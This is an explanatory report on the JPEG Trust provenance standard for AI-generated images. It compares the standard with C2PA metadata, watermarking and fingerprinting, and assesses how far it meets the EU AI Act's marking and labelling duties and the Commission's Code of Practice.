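# JPEG Trust and the labelling of AI-generated images under EU and US rules

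## What JPEG Trust is, and what it means to mark or label an AI image

JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617) is a family of international standards from the committee behind the JPEG image format. The standards are for recording the provenance of an image or other media file (who or what made it, when, and what anyone changed afterwards) and for judging from that record how far to trust the file. An image generator that follows the standard can state inside the file that AI made the picture. Software that receives the file can then read the statement and check that nobody has altered it.

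### Marks and labels

The law treats marks and labels separately, though everyday speech mixes them up. A mark is a machine-readable sign, in a file or attached to it, that AI generated or changed the content, while a label is a notice of the same fact that people can see or hear. Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make a picture of a flooded railway station in the style of an agency photograph, and it circulates online. If the generator put a mark in the file, a news site's software can find it, but a reader looking at the picture can't see it. If an editor prints "AI-generated image" underneath, the site's readers can see that, but the caption does not travel with the file to other websites. A platform that reads the mark can choose whether to turn it into a label, unless a law decides the matter.

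Signed metadata is the most informative kind of mark. The generator writes a statement into the image file saying which model produced the picture and when. It also computes a hash, a short number that changes if even one bit of the picture changes, and digitally signs both the statement and the hash. Software that opens the flood picture recomputes the hash and checks the signature. This establishes who signed the statement and that neither the statement nor the picture has changed since, but not that the statement is true. Signed metadata is also easy to lose, since a screenshot copies the pixels but not the statement. Legitimate edits can cause problems too. *ZK-JPEG* (Near et al., 2026) notes that lossy compression, or blurring part of a picture to protect the people in it, invalidates a camera's signature on a photograph. It proposes a cryptographic proof that the published JPEG is a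 correct compression of an original, which the publisher can keep secret.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that publishes a widely used specification for signed metadata, under the name Content Credentials. Signed metadata can be used for real photographs as well as AI images. With Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, for example, the camera adds a C2PA signature when it takes a picture, as evidence that the picture came from a camera.

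A watermark is embedded in an image's pixels. The generator shifts brightness or colour values in a pattern too faint for people to notice, but a detector designed to look for the pattern can find it. In the draft text for the second edition of JPEG Trust's first part, ISO (2025) says such a watermark can identify the image or store a reference to the fuller record of its history. A screenshot of the flood picture still contains the watermark, so software can follow the reference back to the metadata that the screenshot lost. However, a watermark holds far less information than metadata, and a determined person can damage it. ISO also defines a "visible watermark", such as a line of text across the corner of a picture, which is a label because people can read it directly.

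A fingerprint is a short description computed from a picture's content, and it leaves the picture unchanged. The company that runs the generator computes one for the flood picture and keeps it in a database. When a copy turns up without its metadata, a newsroom can compute the copy's fingerprint and search the database for a match. This works for near duplicates as well as exact ones, but allowing near matches creates a risk of error. ISO notes that a fingerprint, unlike a cryptographic hash, is not statistically unique. The method helps only those who have access to the database.

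A mark of any of these kinds shows how a picture was made, not whether it deceives. ISO's draft separates the two by defining a "generative AI media asset" as one created with AI and machine learning, and reserving "manipulated" for files changed in order to mislead. The flood picture is a generative AI asset whether a magazine uses it openly to illustrate an article on flood risk or a prankster passes it off as news. "Trustworthy", in the same draft, means that people can rely on a file being what it is claimed to be. An AI image can therefore be trustworthy if it is honestly declared, and a genuine photograph is not trustworthy if someone presents it as a picture of a different event.

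### The JPEG Committee and the Fake Media exploration

The Joint Photographic Experts Group, or JPEG Committee, is Working Group 1 of Subcommittee 29, which deals with the coding of audio, pictures and multimedia. The subcommittee is part of JTC 1, the joint committee for information technology run by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The JPEG Committee is also a group of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, under the ITU's Study Group 21. The committee normally meets four times a year, according to the press release on its April meeting (JPEG, 2026).

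For most of its existence the committee has worked on storing pictures in fewer bytes. JPEG (2023) covers more than 30 years of such specifications, including the everyday JPEG format and JPEG 2000, which film distributors and hospitals use. JPEG Trust grew out of JPEG Fake Media, a later exploration of whether to believe a picture. According to JPEG's list of documents on the subject, the first workshop took place on 15 December 2020, before image generators had reached the general public. Four more workshops followed by June 2022, three of them held jointly with an inquiry into NFTs, the tradable blockchain tokens that represent digital items. The committee issued its requirements and a final call for proposals in April 2022, and reported on the responses in October 2022 and January 2023.

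JPEG Trust grew out of concern about misinformation and disinformation. In its overview of the standard, JPEG says misleading media costs more than 500 billion US dollars a year worldwide, though it concedes that the figure is difficult to estimate and shows no calculation. The resulting standard is much broader than the name "Fake Media" suggests. In the draft second edition, ISO describes modification as a normal and legal step in many production pipelines, and the framework gives creators a common way to declare what they did, whatever their reasons. ISO also says that no single model of trust can suit everybody. For example, a picture desk and an insurance company may want to know different things about the same file. The standard therefore lets users set their own rules for judging a file, in what it calls trust profiles.

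The *SC 29 Business Plan 2025* (2026) of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 29, JPEG's parent subcommittee, lists media authentication and provenance as a key area of recent work and cites deepfakes from generative AI as the reason for the urgency.

### Voluntary standards and their draft stages

An ISO standard binds a company only where a law, a contract or a customer's purchasing conditions require the company to follow it. ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany, and they cannot pass laws. The publication of JPEG Trust therefore created no duty to mark AI images.

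A standard's stage indicates how far its text may still change. ISO (2026) explains the sequence in the March issue of *ISO Update*. A Committee Draft first circulates among the experts of the responsible committee. Once they reach consensus, the text goes to ISO's Central Secretariat as a Draft International Standard, and the national bodies vote on it. It passes if at least 75 per cent of those voting approve. The Final Draft International Standard then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. A company can build a product on a Draft International Standard, but may have to rework the product if the text changes after the vote.

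### The four parts

Part 1, the core foundation, defines the framework for writing statements about a file's history, tying them to the file and evaluating them. The committee sent Part 1 for publication in October 2024, according to *JPEG Column*, the meeting reports by Pinheiro, the committee's communication chair. ISO (2025) lists the first edition as 55 pages long and published in January 2025. The second edition adds ways to credit the people behind a work and to declare rights in it.

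The committee announced in its release of 8 June 2026 that the second edition had recently appeared, but this was evidently premature. Four days earlier, the committee's own workplan on the JPEG website still listed the edition as under development, at stage 50.00, ISO's code for the beginning of final approval. The Serbian standards body's record, ISS's *ISO/IEC PRF 21617-1*, shows that the project has been at that stage since 17 February. On 22 June, ISO's catalogue still listed the first edition as the published one, with a note that it was due for revision. After the July meeting in Leiria, Portugal, Pinheiro's *JPEG Column* described the second edition as complete and "progressing towards publication".

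The second edition of ISO/IEC 21617-1 was most likely published on 26 August 2026. *ISO/IEC 21617-1-ed.2.0* (2026), an entry from the Slovak reseller Normservis, gives that date of issue and a length of 73 pages. By 2 September, another reseller, technickenormy.cz, had marked its entry for the first edition, *ISO/IEC 21617-1:2025* (2025), "no longer valid", which is consistent with that date. On 10 September the committee's overview still listed the second edition as under development, but the overview also has an old title for Part 2, so it seems out of date. Resellers are not ISO, but a specific date and page count from a shop that offers the document for sale deserve more weight than the overview.

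Part 2 gives users material for building trust profiles and expands Part 1's coverage of the reports those profiles produce. It reached Committee Draft in October 2025, as JPEG (2025) announced after its Nuremberg meeting. The German public could comment on the Draft International Standard, DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 21617-2* (2026), until 7 July 2026. The committee met in Leiria that same week and promoted the text to Final Draft, which makes Part 2 the unfinished part closest to publication.

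Part 3 covers watermarking tools and methods for assessing them. It matters most for images that lose their metadata before they reach the reader, like the screenshot of the flood. JPEG (2026) reported a Committee Draft from the Sydney meeting in January 2026. The text went out for a vote as a Draft International Standard in April and was still at that stage in July. The committee has linked the assessment methods to a competition at the 2026 IEEE International Conference on Image Processing. Its events page describes a benchmark that measures how much a watermark distorts the picture and how well it withstands attacks.

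Part 4 is reference software, meaning working implementations of the standard that developers can study and compare with their own. It too reached the Draft International Standard stage in April 2026, and it was still at that stage in July. The committee intends to add more implementations and test datasets.

This four-part division may not last. Pinheiro reports from Leiria that the committee is considering a new structure that would deal separately with the core framework; provenance, attribution and rights declarations; watermarking; and "emerging detection technologies". None of the current four parts is devoted to detection.

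The committee next met in Hangzhou, China, at a meeting scheduled for 19 to 23 October 2026 (JPEG, 2026). It is not yet clear what it decided there about JPEG Trust. Pinheiro's column had no report on the meeting as of 22 November. *我国将依托标准赋能全球多媒体技术进步* (周, 2026), an article from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, covers a seminar held alongside the subcommittee's session, but it focuses on China's role in multimedia standards and mentions no decision on JPEG Trust. The July stages are therefore the latest confirmed ones for Parts 2, 3 and 4.

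JPEG (2026) scheduled the first JPEG Trust Summit for 12 and 13 November at the Alan Turing Institute in London. On 1 December the committee's events page still listed it as upcoming, without proceedings. The programme listed a walk through "a first deployment" of the standard on the opening day and an illustration from "a second deployment" on the next. If these are literally the first two deployments, practical use of JPEG Trust is only beginning, nearly two years after Part 1 came out.

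The summit programme also included a session on policy in the European Union, the United States and China. Lawmakers have begun to call for marks and labels while the standard is still being developed, in the EU through the AI Act and in the United States through California state law. Neither law requires anyone to use JPEG Trust, but a company that adopts it will want to know whether a file that follows the standard would meet these rules. That depends first on what the file contains.

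## How JPEG Trust marks an AI-generated image and how the mark is read

When an image generator that follows JPEG Trust makes the flood picture, it also writes a short record of how the picture was made. ISO's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), the August 2025 draft of Part 1's second edition, sets out what the record contains and where it goes in the file. The published edition may differ in details.

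### What the generator and the editor write

The generator first writes a "trust declaration", a kind of manifest that software can write only when it creates a picture. The declaration contains two statements, which ISO calls assertions. One describes a single action, `c2pa.created`. It records the time in the `when` field and the picture's origin in the `digitalSourceType` field, and can also include the tool's name. If AI made the picture from scratch, the origin field holds a web address ending in `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. This code comes from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which maintains metadata standards for news. Another code covers pictures that AI made partly from existing images; cameras use `digitalCapture`.

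The other assertion contains the hash that ties the declaration to the picture. Because the declaration sits in the same file as the picture, and a hash cannot cover itself, this assertion also lists the bytes that the hash leaves out. In ISO's sample, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960.

The generator then lists both assertions in a "claim", with a hash for each, and signs the claim. If someone changes the origin code, it no longer matches its hash, and if they update the hash to match, the signature becomes invalid. A certificate identifies the signer. The standard lets creators encrypt some assertions for privacy, but not the list of actions, so anyone can read the AI-origin code.

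All of this goes into a container format called JUMBF (JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format), in which labelled boxes sit inside other boxes. The outermost box, labelled `c2pa`, is the "trust record". An ordinary JPEG file stores it in APP11 segments, which hold at most 64 kilobytes each, so a long record takes up several in a row. Some files cannot hold a record, such as a JPEG XL file without the box structure. The creator can then keep the record elsewhere, for example in an online repository.

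Suppose a designer crops the flood picture. The generator's hash no longer matches, so the editing software adds a second manifest with a `c2pa.cropped` action, a hash of the cropped picture and its own signature. It can also note the reason for the edit and the region affected. The newest manifest is the "active" one, and only its hash can match the cropped picture. ISO wants each signer to validate the earlier records before adding to them, and treats an unrecorded change like a broken chain.

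### From trust indicators to a trust report

A newsroom that receives the picture runs software to check the signature, the certificate and the hash of each assertion. One invalid assertion invalidates the whole manifest. The software collects the results and the manifests' contents as trust indicators, such as the origin code and the status `claimSignature.validated`. Indicators can also come from outside the record. One of ISO's samples includes a detection program's estimate of 0.95 for the probability that AI made the picture. The absence of any manifests in a file is also an indicator.

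The newsroom then applies its trust profile, a text file of named tests. Each test has a formula and a sentence to print for each possible result. The resulting trust report lists the results and the matching sentences. A profile can also produce an overall result, which is either true or false (`jpt:profile_compliance`) or a score between 0 and 1 (`jpt:profile_score`).

A news desk and an advertising agency might both receive the cropped flood picture with the designer's rights statement attached. The news desk accepts only camera pictures as news photographs. The agency accepts AI pictures if their origin is declared and it has permission to use them commercially.

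| Test | Trust indicator | News desk's report | Agency's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and hash | Both valid | Pass | Pass |
| Origin | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` | Fail, not from a camera | Pass, AI origin declared |
| Later edits | One signed crop | Pass | Pass |
| Rights | Commercial use allowed | Not tested | Pass |
| Overall compliance | | False | True |

The two reports contain the same facts about the picture but give different results for its suitability. "Compliance" here means compliance with the chosen profile, which may have nothing to do with the law. ISO's sample profile for generative AI returns "true" only if AI made the picture and nobody changed it afterwards, so a genuine photograph fails.

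Profiles are easy to get wrong, as the samples in the draft show. The test for later edits looks for an entry called `manifest`, but the sample indicator sets call it `manifests`. In the camera example, the report therefore lists no modifications after creation, although the file contains a later manifest. That manifest only adds metadata, but the test would also miss a crop.

The sample test for AI origin has a different weakness: it checks only the declaration. If a photograph is taken with a camera that follows the standard and later altered with AI, the declaration still shows a camera. The report would state that generative AI did not produce the picture, which is true but of little use to a news desk that wants to know about AI alterations. To find those, the desk would also have to test the actions in every later manifest. The example profiles that JPEG plans for Part 2 may help with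 this.

### What JPEG Trust takes from C2PA and what it adds

The record in the flood picture is almost entirely C2PA's design. ISO adopts C2PA's manifests, assertions, claims and signatures, along with the methods for hashing, signing and embedding them. It calls a C2PA manifest a "trust manifest" and a C2PA manifest store a "trust record". Unless the standard specifies otherwise, C2PA's boxes are also JPEG Trust boxes.

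JPEG Trust adds a type of manifest that C2PA lacks, the declaration, and explains how to embed records in additional JPEG formats, including JPEG 2000. It also defines a few assertions of its own, such as `jpt.rights` for licence terms and `jpt.mod-extent` for a numerical measure of how far an image differs from a reference version. Its larger addition is a system of trust indicators, profiles and reports, which matters more for reading marks than for writing them. A generator that already writes C2PA manifests therefore needs to do little more to mark its images under JPEG Trust.

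The two specifications can come to differ, however, because the draft refers to version 2.1 of C2PA's specification, and under ISO's rules a dated reference does not extend to later versions. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft study, recommends version 2.3 or later for devices that sign pictures offline. From that version on, a certificate can show how secure the signing environment was. With a profile based only on version 2.1, software could check who signed the flood picture but would have no standard way to tell whether it was signed in a well-protected data centre or on a poorly protected laptop.

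### The watermark in Part 3

Part 3 covers the watermark that can be used to find the trust record when a screenshot has lost it. JPEG's *Media Asset Watermarking Use Cases and Requirements* (2026) describes a generator that puts one copy of the record in the file and another in an online repository. The watermark holds the record's unique identifier, which the reader's software uses to find the copy in the repository. A generator can also put the same watermark in every picture it makes, which identifies the model but doesn't lead to an individual record.

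The committee does not plan to impose a single watermark. Its requirements describe embedding and extraction as "algorithm-agnostic". They include a standard way to signal that a watermark is present, identify the technique and point to a repository, as well as standard tests of image quality and robustness. JPEG's June release also mentions "specific tools", so the draft may describe particular methods, but the requirements make none compulsory.

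Two generators could therefore both follow Part 3 and still need different detectors. The requirement to identify the technique helps only if the reader can find that information. JPEG suggests documenting the watermarking process in the trust record, but the screenshot has lost that record. A newsroom with only the screenshot would have to try every detector available to it or use a service that does so.

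### The 2026 benchmark

The competition linked to Part 3 opened in February 2026. Under the rules in JPEG (2026), each entry must hide a random 100-bit sequence in a picture and later read it back without the unmarked original. Five measures assess the damage to the picture. PSNR and its weighted variant wPSNR compare pixel values, SSIM compares structure, JND relates to the smallest difference people can notice, and FID compares the statistics of whole sets of images.

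Robustness depends on the bit error rate, the share of bits that the detector reads wrongly. If 4 of the 100 bits are wrong, the rate is 0.04. The organisers measure it after four classes of alteration:

- signal processing, such as noise, blurring and changes of brightness
- geometric changes, including rotation, resizing, cropping and flipping
- compression with JPEG 1, JPEG 2000, JPEG XS, JPEG XL and JPEG AI
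- editing with generative AI

The entries are ranked separately for each class, and the entry with the best results across most classes wins. The leading entries are also tested on pictures that the teams have not seen.

A detector can tolerate a fair number of bit errors with little risk of a chance match. Suppose it accepts a picture when at least 90 of the 100 bits match a known identifier, and an unmarked picture yields random bits. About 1.94 × 10¹³ of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.27 × 10³⁰) possible sequences have 90 or more matches, so the chance of a false match is about 1.5 in 10¹⁷. Searching a repository of a billion identifiers raises that chance to at most about 1.5 in 100 million.

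This calculation assumes that each bit is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Real detectors may behave differently on unmarked pictures, and JPEG's list of measures does not include the rate of false alarms on such pictures. The calculation also leaves out deliberate forgery. Young and colleagues warn that people can forge a watermark if they know the algorithm, and the competition requires the top three teams to publish their code. Publication lets other researchers check the results, but a company that adopted a winning method would need some other protection against forgery, such as secret keys.

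The organisers planned to announce the top three teams on 30 April and have the winners present their method at the image-processing conference in September. The competition's page gives this timetable but no winners or scores. *Assessing media authenticity through watermarking* (Bhowmik, Alotabi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the same conference, may report results, but it is under embargo until publication. For now, the benchmark shows how the committee wants to test watermarks but not how well they perform.

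### Where each layer fails

Screenshots lose metadata, and Young and colleagues report that some social media sites also remove it during upload. ISO advises against trusting pictures shared through applications that strip metadata. This advice is severe because it also counts against honest photographers who post their pictures on such sites.

A company deciding how to mark its pictures would need to know how often each platform removes the record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a suitable measure called durability, the probability that a signal readable before distribution is still readable after the changes that files typically undergo on their actual route. If 1,000 marked pictures went through a platform's normal upload process and 900 came out with a readable record, the record's durability on that route would be 0.9. A watermark's durability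 on the same route could be quite different, which is the main argument for using both a record and a watermark.

Young and colleagues examined how much such combinations help in a favourable case, where a generator runs in a secure data centre, signs a C2PA manifest, adds a watermark and stores a fingerprint, and databases link all three. A check of the manifest has three possible results, and checks of the watermark and the fingerprint have five each. Of the 75 possible combinations of results, they identified 60 that could arise from known attacks and errors. Only 20 of these 60 give high confidence that the file is the one the generator signed and that its statements are unchanged.

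In each of those 20 combinations, either the file contains a valid manifest whose hash matches the picture, or a watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the picture. A fingerprint alone is never enough. The proportion of 20 in 60 does not indicate how often a check will succeed, because the combinations are not equally common. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable mark until C2PA is more widely used. Their preference for C2PA manifests deserves some caution because Microsoft co-founded C2PA, but their reason, that only a cryptographic hash can show that a file is an exact copy, is sound.

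This reasoning limits what Part 3 can do for the screenshot of the flood. The watermark may lead the newsroom to the right record, but the hash in that record will not match because the screenshot is a new file with different data. Young and colleagues class such results as low-confidence and recommend them for forensic investigators but not for display to the public. A journalist who recovers the record has a good lead on where the picture came from, but still has to find out whether anyone changed it.

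A signed statement can be false even when every signature and hash checks out. For example, a person who controls the signing software could mark the flood picture as a camera photograph. Young and colleagues consider this risk much greater on personal computers, where the owner can modify any program, than in a data centre. To address it, JPEG Trust lets a profile specify which signers to accept, so the protection depends on the quality of that list and how quickly someone removes a compromised signer from it.

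An accurate mark can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe another case, in which someone makes an insignificant AI edit to a genuine photograph to discredit it. The mark correctly records the use of AI, but a site that displays only "AI-generated or modified" makes the photograph look fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing readers which part of the picture changed. JPEG Trust has a field for this, but editing software does not have to fill it in. The numerical measure in `jpt.mod-extent` is a poor substitute, because removing one person from a crowd may change very few pixels.

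The chain of manifests also depends on honest editors, as Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues (2025) point out for both C2PA and JPEG Trust in *JPEGs Just Got Snipped*. Whoever crops the picture signs the new manifest, and readers have to believe that person's account of the edit. The designer could record cropping the flood picture but omit painting in a stranded passenger.

Perazzo and colleagues propose a signature that stays valid after cropping. The creator signs each small block of the picture separately, together with its position. Whoever crops the picture merges the signatures of the remaining blocks into one short signature, without a secret key. Any other change makes the signature invalid, so readers no longer have to trust the person who cropped the picture. But websites also shrink and recompress pictures, and Perazzo and colleagues leave a compact signature that stays valid after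 both cropping and compression as an open problem.

Finally, a missing mark proves nothing about a picture's origin. The flood picture may have lost its mark, or it may come from a generator that never wrote one. Most genuine photographs have no signed record either. ISO's sample profile words a negative result as "This media asset was not produced by generative AI". A profile that treats a missing declaration as a negative result would print that sentence for every unmarked AI image. A safer profile would have a separate result for "origin unknown".

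Detection programs can help with unmarked pictures, and JPEG Trust can include their estimates as trust indicators. Young and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's own detectors may be about 95 per cent accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. Even a detector this accurate gives many false alarms if AI images are uncommon. If a newsroom checks 2,000 unmarked pictures, of which 100 are AI-generated, and the detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both AI images and genuine photographs, it will flag 95 of the AI images. It will also wrongly flag 95 of the 1,900 genuine photographs, so half of its warnings will be false.

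## What the EU AI Act requires, and how far JPEG Trust meets it

The EU's AI Act requires the company that offers the image generator to mark the flood picture. A magazine or advertising agency that generates and publishes such a picture may have to label it. The Act calls the company a provider, because it develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and calls the magazine or agency a deployer, because it uses an AI system in its work. JPEG Trust is mainly useful to providers.

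### Duties, dates and fines

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. Their technical solutions must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The duty does not cover AI that only assists with standard editing or leaves the substance of the input unchanged.

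Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deep fakes. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" broadly, to include anything that could plausibly exist. Under that interpretation, the flood picture is probably a deep fake even if the station is invented. A magazine that generates the picture and prints it as a realistic scene has to label it. The Act exempts purely personal use, so a prankster who posts it privately does not have to label it, but the generator's provider still has to mark the file. Works that are evidently artistic or satirical need only a disclosure that does not spoil them.

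Under Article 50(5), people must receive this information clearly and no later than when they first encounter the content. For marks, the Commission takes this to mean the moment someone checks a picture, so the detector's result must be clear, but the picture needs no visible sign.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A late amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, and that deadline has now passed. Nobody has to mark pictures generated before August.

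The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so one with a turnover of €10 million risks up to €300,000. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules, except where the same provider developed both the AI system and the general-purpose model it is built on. The Commission's AI Office supervises those systems.

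### What the guidelines add on marking

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they show what the Commission expects, and several points are directly relevant to JPEG Trust.

Article 50(2) requires both a mark and a means of detecting it. The European Commission wants providers to rely on publicly available industry-standard detection that any third party can implement, ideally on the user's device. Where no such standard exists, as with watermarks, providers may use their own detectors for a limited time. Metadata alone is enough only in narrow cases, such as a car's navigation system whose pictures cannot leave the car.

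JPEG Trust also offers more than the law requires. Providers do not have to keep a picture's full history, so the AI-origin code matters for compliance, while the record of later crops and the licence terms are extras. The second edition of JPEG Trust's core part adds ways to credit the people behind a work, but the Commission says that marking should not involve processing information about a picture's creator. A generator that adds such credits automatically would need a separate justification under data protection law.

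Providers also have to decide which AI edits need a mark. The Commission exempts minor cropping, noise reduction and face blurring, but not adding or removing a person when this changes the picture's meaning. JPEG Trust can record any of these edits, but it cannot determine whether an edit changed the meaning.

### The Code, requirement by requirement

More detailed requirements are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Signing is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have assessed the Code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. However, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence. Companies that don't sign have to justify their own methods, and the guidelines suggest comparing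 these with the Code's measures.

For images that can circulate online, the Code currently requires two layers of marking: signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. This matches the advice in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), an expert study for the Commission. Fingerprints are optional and never sufficient alone. A provider that implemented only Part 1 of JPEG Trust would have one of the two required layers.

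| Requirement | What JPEG Trust offers | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, time-stamped metadata stating AI origin | Trust declaration (Part 1) | Supplied |
| Imperceptible watermark | Signalling and assessment methods, no compulsory watermark (Part 3) | Draft only |
| Preservation of existing metadata marks | Chain of manifests (Part 1) | Partly supplied |
| Free detector for each mark | Checkable format (Part 1), reference software (Part 4) | Format supplied, software in draft, public service left out |
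| Tests of robustness | Assessment methods (Part 3) | Draft, narrower than the Code |
| Interoperable watermark detection by 2 February 2027 | Way to identify the watermarking technique (Part 3) | Draft, doubtful for screenshots |
| Visible "AI" icon or equivalent, for deployers | None | Left out |

Signed metadata is the best fit. The provider still has to protect its signing keys, and the Code makes an exception where it cannot, for instance when a model runs on a user's own computer. That exception is sensible, but it covers the setting in which Young and colleagues considered false signed statements most likely.

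If somebody feeds the marked flood picture into another generator to turn day into night, a signatory has to keep the existing metadata marks as far as is technically feasible. JPEG Trust's chain of manifests can hold them. Signatories must also forbid the deliberate removal of marks in their terms of use, which no file format can do for them. Records most often disappear when pictures are shared on social media, but Article 50 does not cover sites that merely distribute pictures, because they are neither providers nor deployers. The Commission only encourages these sites to preserve marks.

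The detector can be software, an online service or a public specification from which anyone can build one. JPEG Trust is a specification, but ISO sells the text and the Code requires free access to detection. Free software that reads the marks would solve this problem, so Part 4 is more important than its title suggests. Even then, the provider would need an interface for the general public and a signed, downloadable result containing a hash of the picture, the detector's identity and the time. The Code also requires the provider to delete uploaded pictures immediately after the check. A trust report could supply the content of the result, but the provider would have to build the rest of the service.

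The Code's robustness tests go further than JPEG's 2026 watermarking competition. Both cover cropping, compression and regeneration by AI, but the Code adds printing and scanning, photographing a screen, and attacks in which someone copies a mark onto another picture. It also requires providers to measure errors on content without their own marks. Fritz likewise recommends reporting false alarms, which JPEG's competition does not measure. Good results in the competition would therefore be useful evidence, but an inspector would need more. Providers may use internal benchmarks for now because the AI Office has not yet endorsed common ones. JPEG's assessment methods could become a candidate for endorsement if the committee filled these gaps.

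The requirement with a date attached is the hardest for JPEG Trust to meet. By 2 February 2027, signatories have to make their watermark detectors interoperable by at least one of these routes:

- a public, standard access method that sends a query to the right detector
- a "signpost", an openly readable mark in the content that identifies the detector to use
- a shared detector run by a consortium that any signatory can join
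- another solution that achieves comparable interoperability

Part 3's plan to identify the watermarking technique resembles a signpost. To survive a screenshot, the signpost would have to be in the pixels and not only in the trust record. Part 3 is still a draft, so a provider with a February deadline cannot safely wait for it.

### The icon and the trust report

The Code requires deployers to use a label whose main visual element is the capital letters "AI". The EU offers free icons with these letters alone or with the word "generated" or "modified" added. In user tests for the Commission, the versions with a word were noticeably clearer. The icon must be visible without clicking, for example in the top right corner of a picture.

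The Code's drafters state that the label informs people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness. It should not be confused with the overall score that a JPEG Trust report can give a picture. In the earlier example, the flood picture failed the news desk's profile and passed the advertising agency's, but the icon would be the same in both places. A website that wants to automate its labels should therefore use the indicator for AI origin and ignore the overall score. If it showed the icon only when a picture failed its profile, readers would learn to take the "AI" label to mean that a picture is fake.

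The origin indicator also cannot show whether the law requires a label, because that depends on whether the picture resembles something that could exist and would mislead people, which the metadata does not record. A cautious publisher could label every picture that has an AI-origin code, but that would include cartoons and pictures of dragons. Fritz describes a further risk, sometimes called the implied truth effect, that when only some AI pictures have labels, people may take the rest as genuine.

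A task force under the Code is to explore an interactive second layer for the icon that would show provenance data and what AI changed. JPEG Trust already has fields for both, so it could become more useful to deployers if this layer is added.

### The legal weight of an ISO standard

Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". Under this wording, standards can serve as evidence, but none is compulsory. The European Commission defines the state of the art as established good practice, which excludes experimental methods. Part 1 of JPEG Trust is a published international standard, so it is reasonable evidence of accepted practice in signed metadata. Part 3 is still a draft, so it is much weaker evidence of accepted practice in watermarking. In either case, the provider must still show that its system works.

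If the Commission requests a European standard and publishes its reference in the Official Journal, products that follow this harmonised standard benefit from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. JPEG Trust is not a harmonised standard. The presumption in Article 40 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, covers the requirements for high-risk AI systems and the obligations for general-purpose AI models. It does not cover Article 50, so even a European edition of JPEG Trust would not give providers a presumption under Article 40 that their marks comply.

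The guidelines make this slightly less clear, because the Commission expects "harmonised standards" for detection to emerge but does not explain what legal effect they would have. The standardisation request it cites concerns high-risk systems. The most likely reading is that such standards would be strong evidence of the state of the art but would not shift the burden of proof.

The Code does not mention JPEG Trust or C2PA. It requires signatories to adopt "relevant established standards or best practices" for metadata, and states that interoperability standards are still missing for everything except signed metadata. C2PA's specification clearly qualifies as an established standard, and JPEG Trust probably does too, because its record is built from C2PA's.

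The Code also mentions a possible EU repository of recognised standards and technologies that the AI Office and the AI Board have assessed, but gives no opening date or list of entries. A listing there would help a provider more than JPEG Trust's ISO number does, because it would reflect an assessment against the Code's own requirements.

### The choice between JPEG Trust and C2PA

The argument for JPEG Trust is largely about who controls the rules. JPEG's *Media Representation Standards in the Age of AI* (2026), a workshop announcement, lists regulatory compliance among the new challenges for digital media and says international standards have a fundamental role in meeting them. National standards bodies vote on JPEG Trust, whereas C2PA is an industry group. Fritz lends this argument some support, describing C2PA's design process as largely closed to the public and criticising Adobe's list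 of accepted certificates as opaque and centred on vendors.

However, Fritz's study does not endorse JPEG's alternative. Its chapter on standards mentions the old Fake Media initiative and calls the media committees' work "early-stage". Fritz finished the manuscript in October 2025, nine months after Part 1 came out, so this was already out of date for signed metadata. The description was still fair for watermarking, where JPEG had not yet reached a Committee Draft.

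Most of Fritz's technical criticisms of C2PA also apply to JPEG Trust, because the two share a format. They go beyond the risk of false signed statements:

- The format combines several layers of data structures, which makes it hard to implement. JPEG Trust puts profiles and reports on top of them.
- Signing certificates can be expensive, and Fritz objects that C2PA accepts expired and even revoked ones.
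- A record often exceeds 10 kilobytes, which gives websites a reason to strip it.
- When the record is stored online, the server's operator can see who is checking which picture.

The objection about expired certificates is the weakest of these, because a secure time stamp can show that somebody signed a picture while the certificate was still valid. Revoked certificates are a more serious problem. JPEG Trust's profiles help somewhat, since nobody has to adopt one vendor's list of signers. But most users will want a ready-made list, and whoever maintains a popular one will have much the same power as that vendor.

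C2PA has a great advantage over JPEG Trust in deployment. Fritz cites its use in Adobe's Photoshop, Google's plans to show it in search results, and a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare that preserves the metadata. C2PA also has its own ISO project, ISO 22144, which is meant to make Content Credentials an international standard. If that succeeds, ISO approval will no longer distinguish JPEG Trust from C2PA. As long as JPEG Trust borrows its core from C2PA, the industry group behind C2PA still makes most of the design decisions first, so governance through ISO also achieves less than it seems to.

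A provider does not have to choose strictly between C2PA and JPEG Trust. An image generator can write C2PA manifests to reach the widest audience, and a newsroom can still evaluate them with a JPEG Trust profile. Adopting JPEG Trust's own additions is riskier because C2PA readers may not be able to process them.

### Who has signed, and what they use

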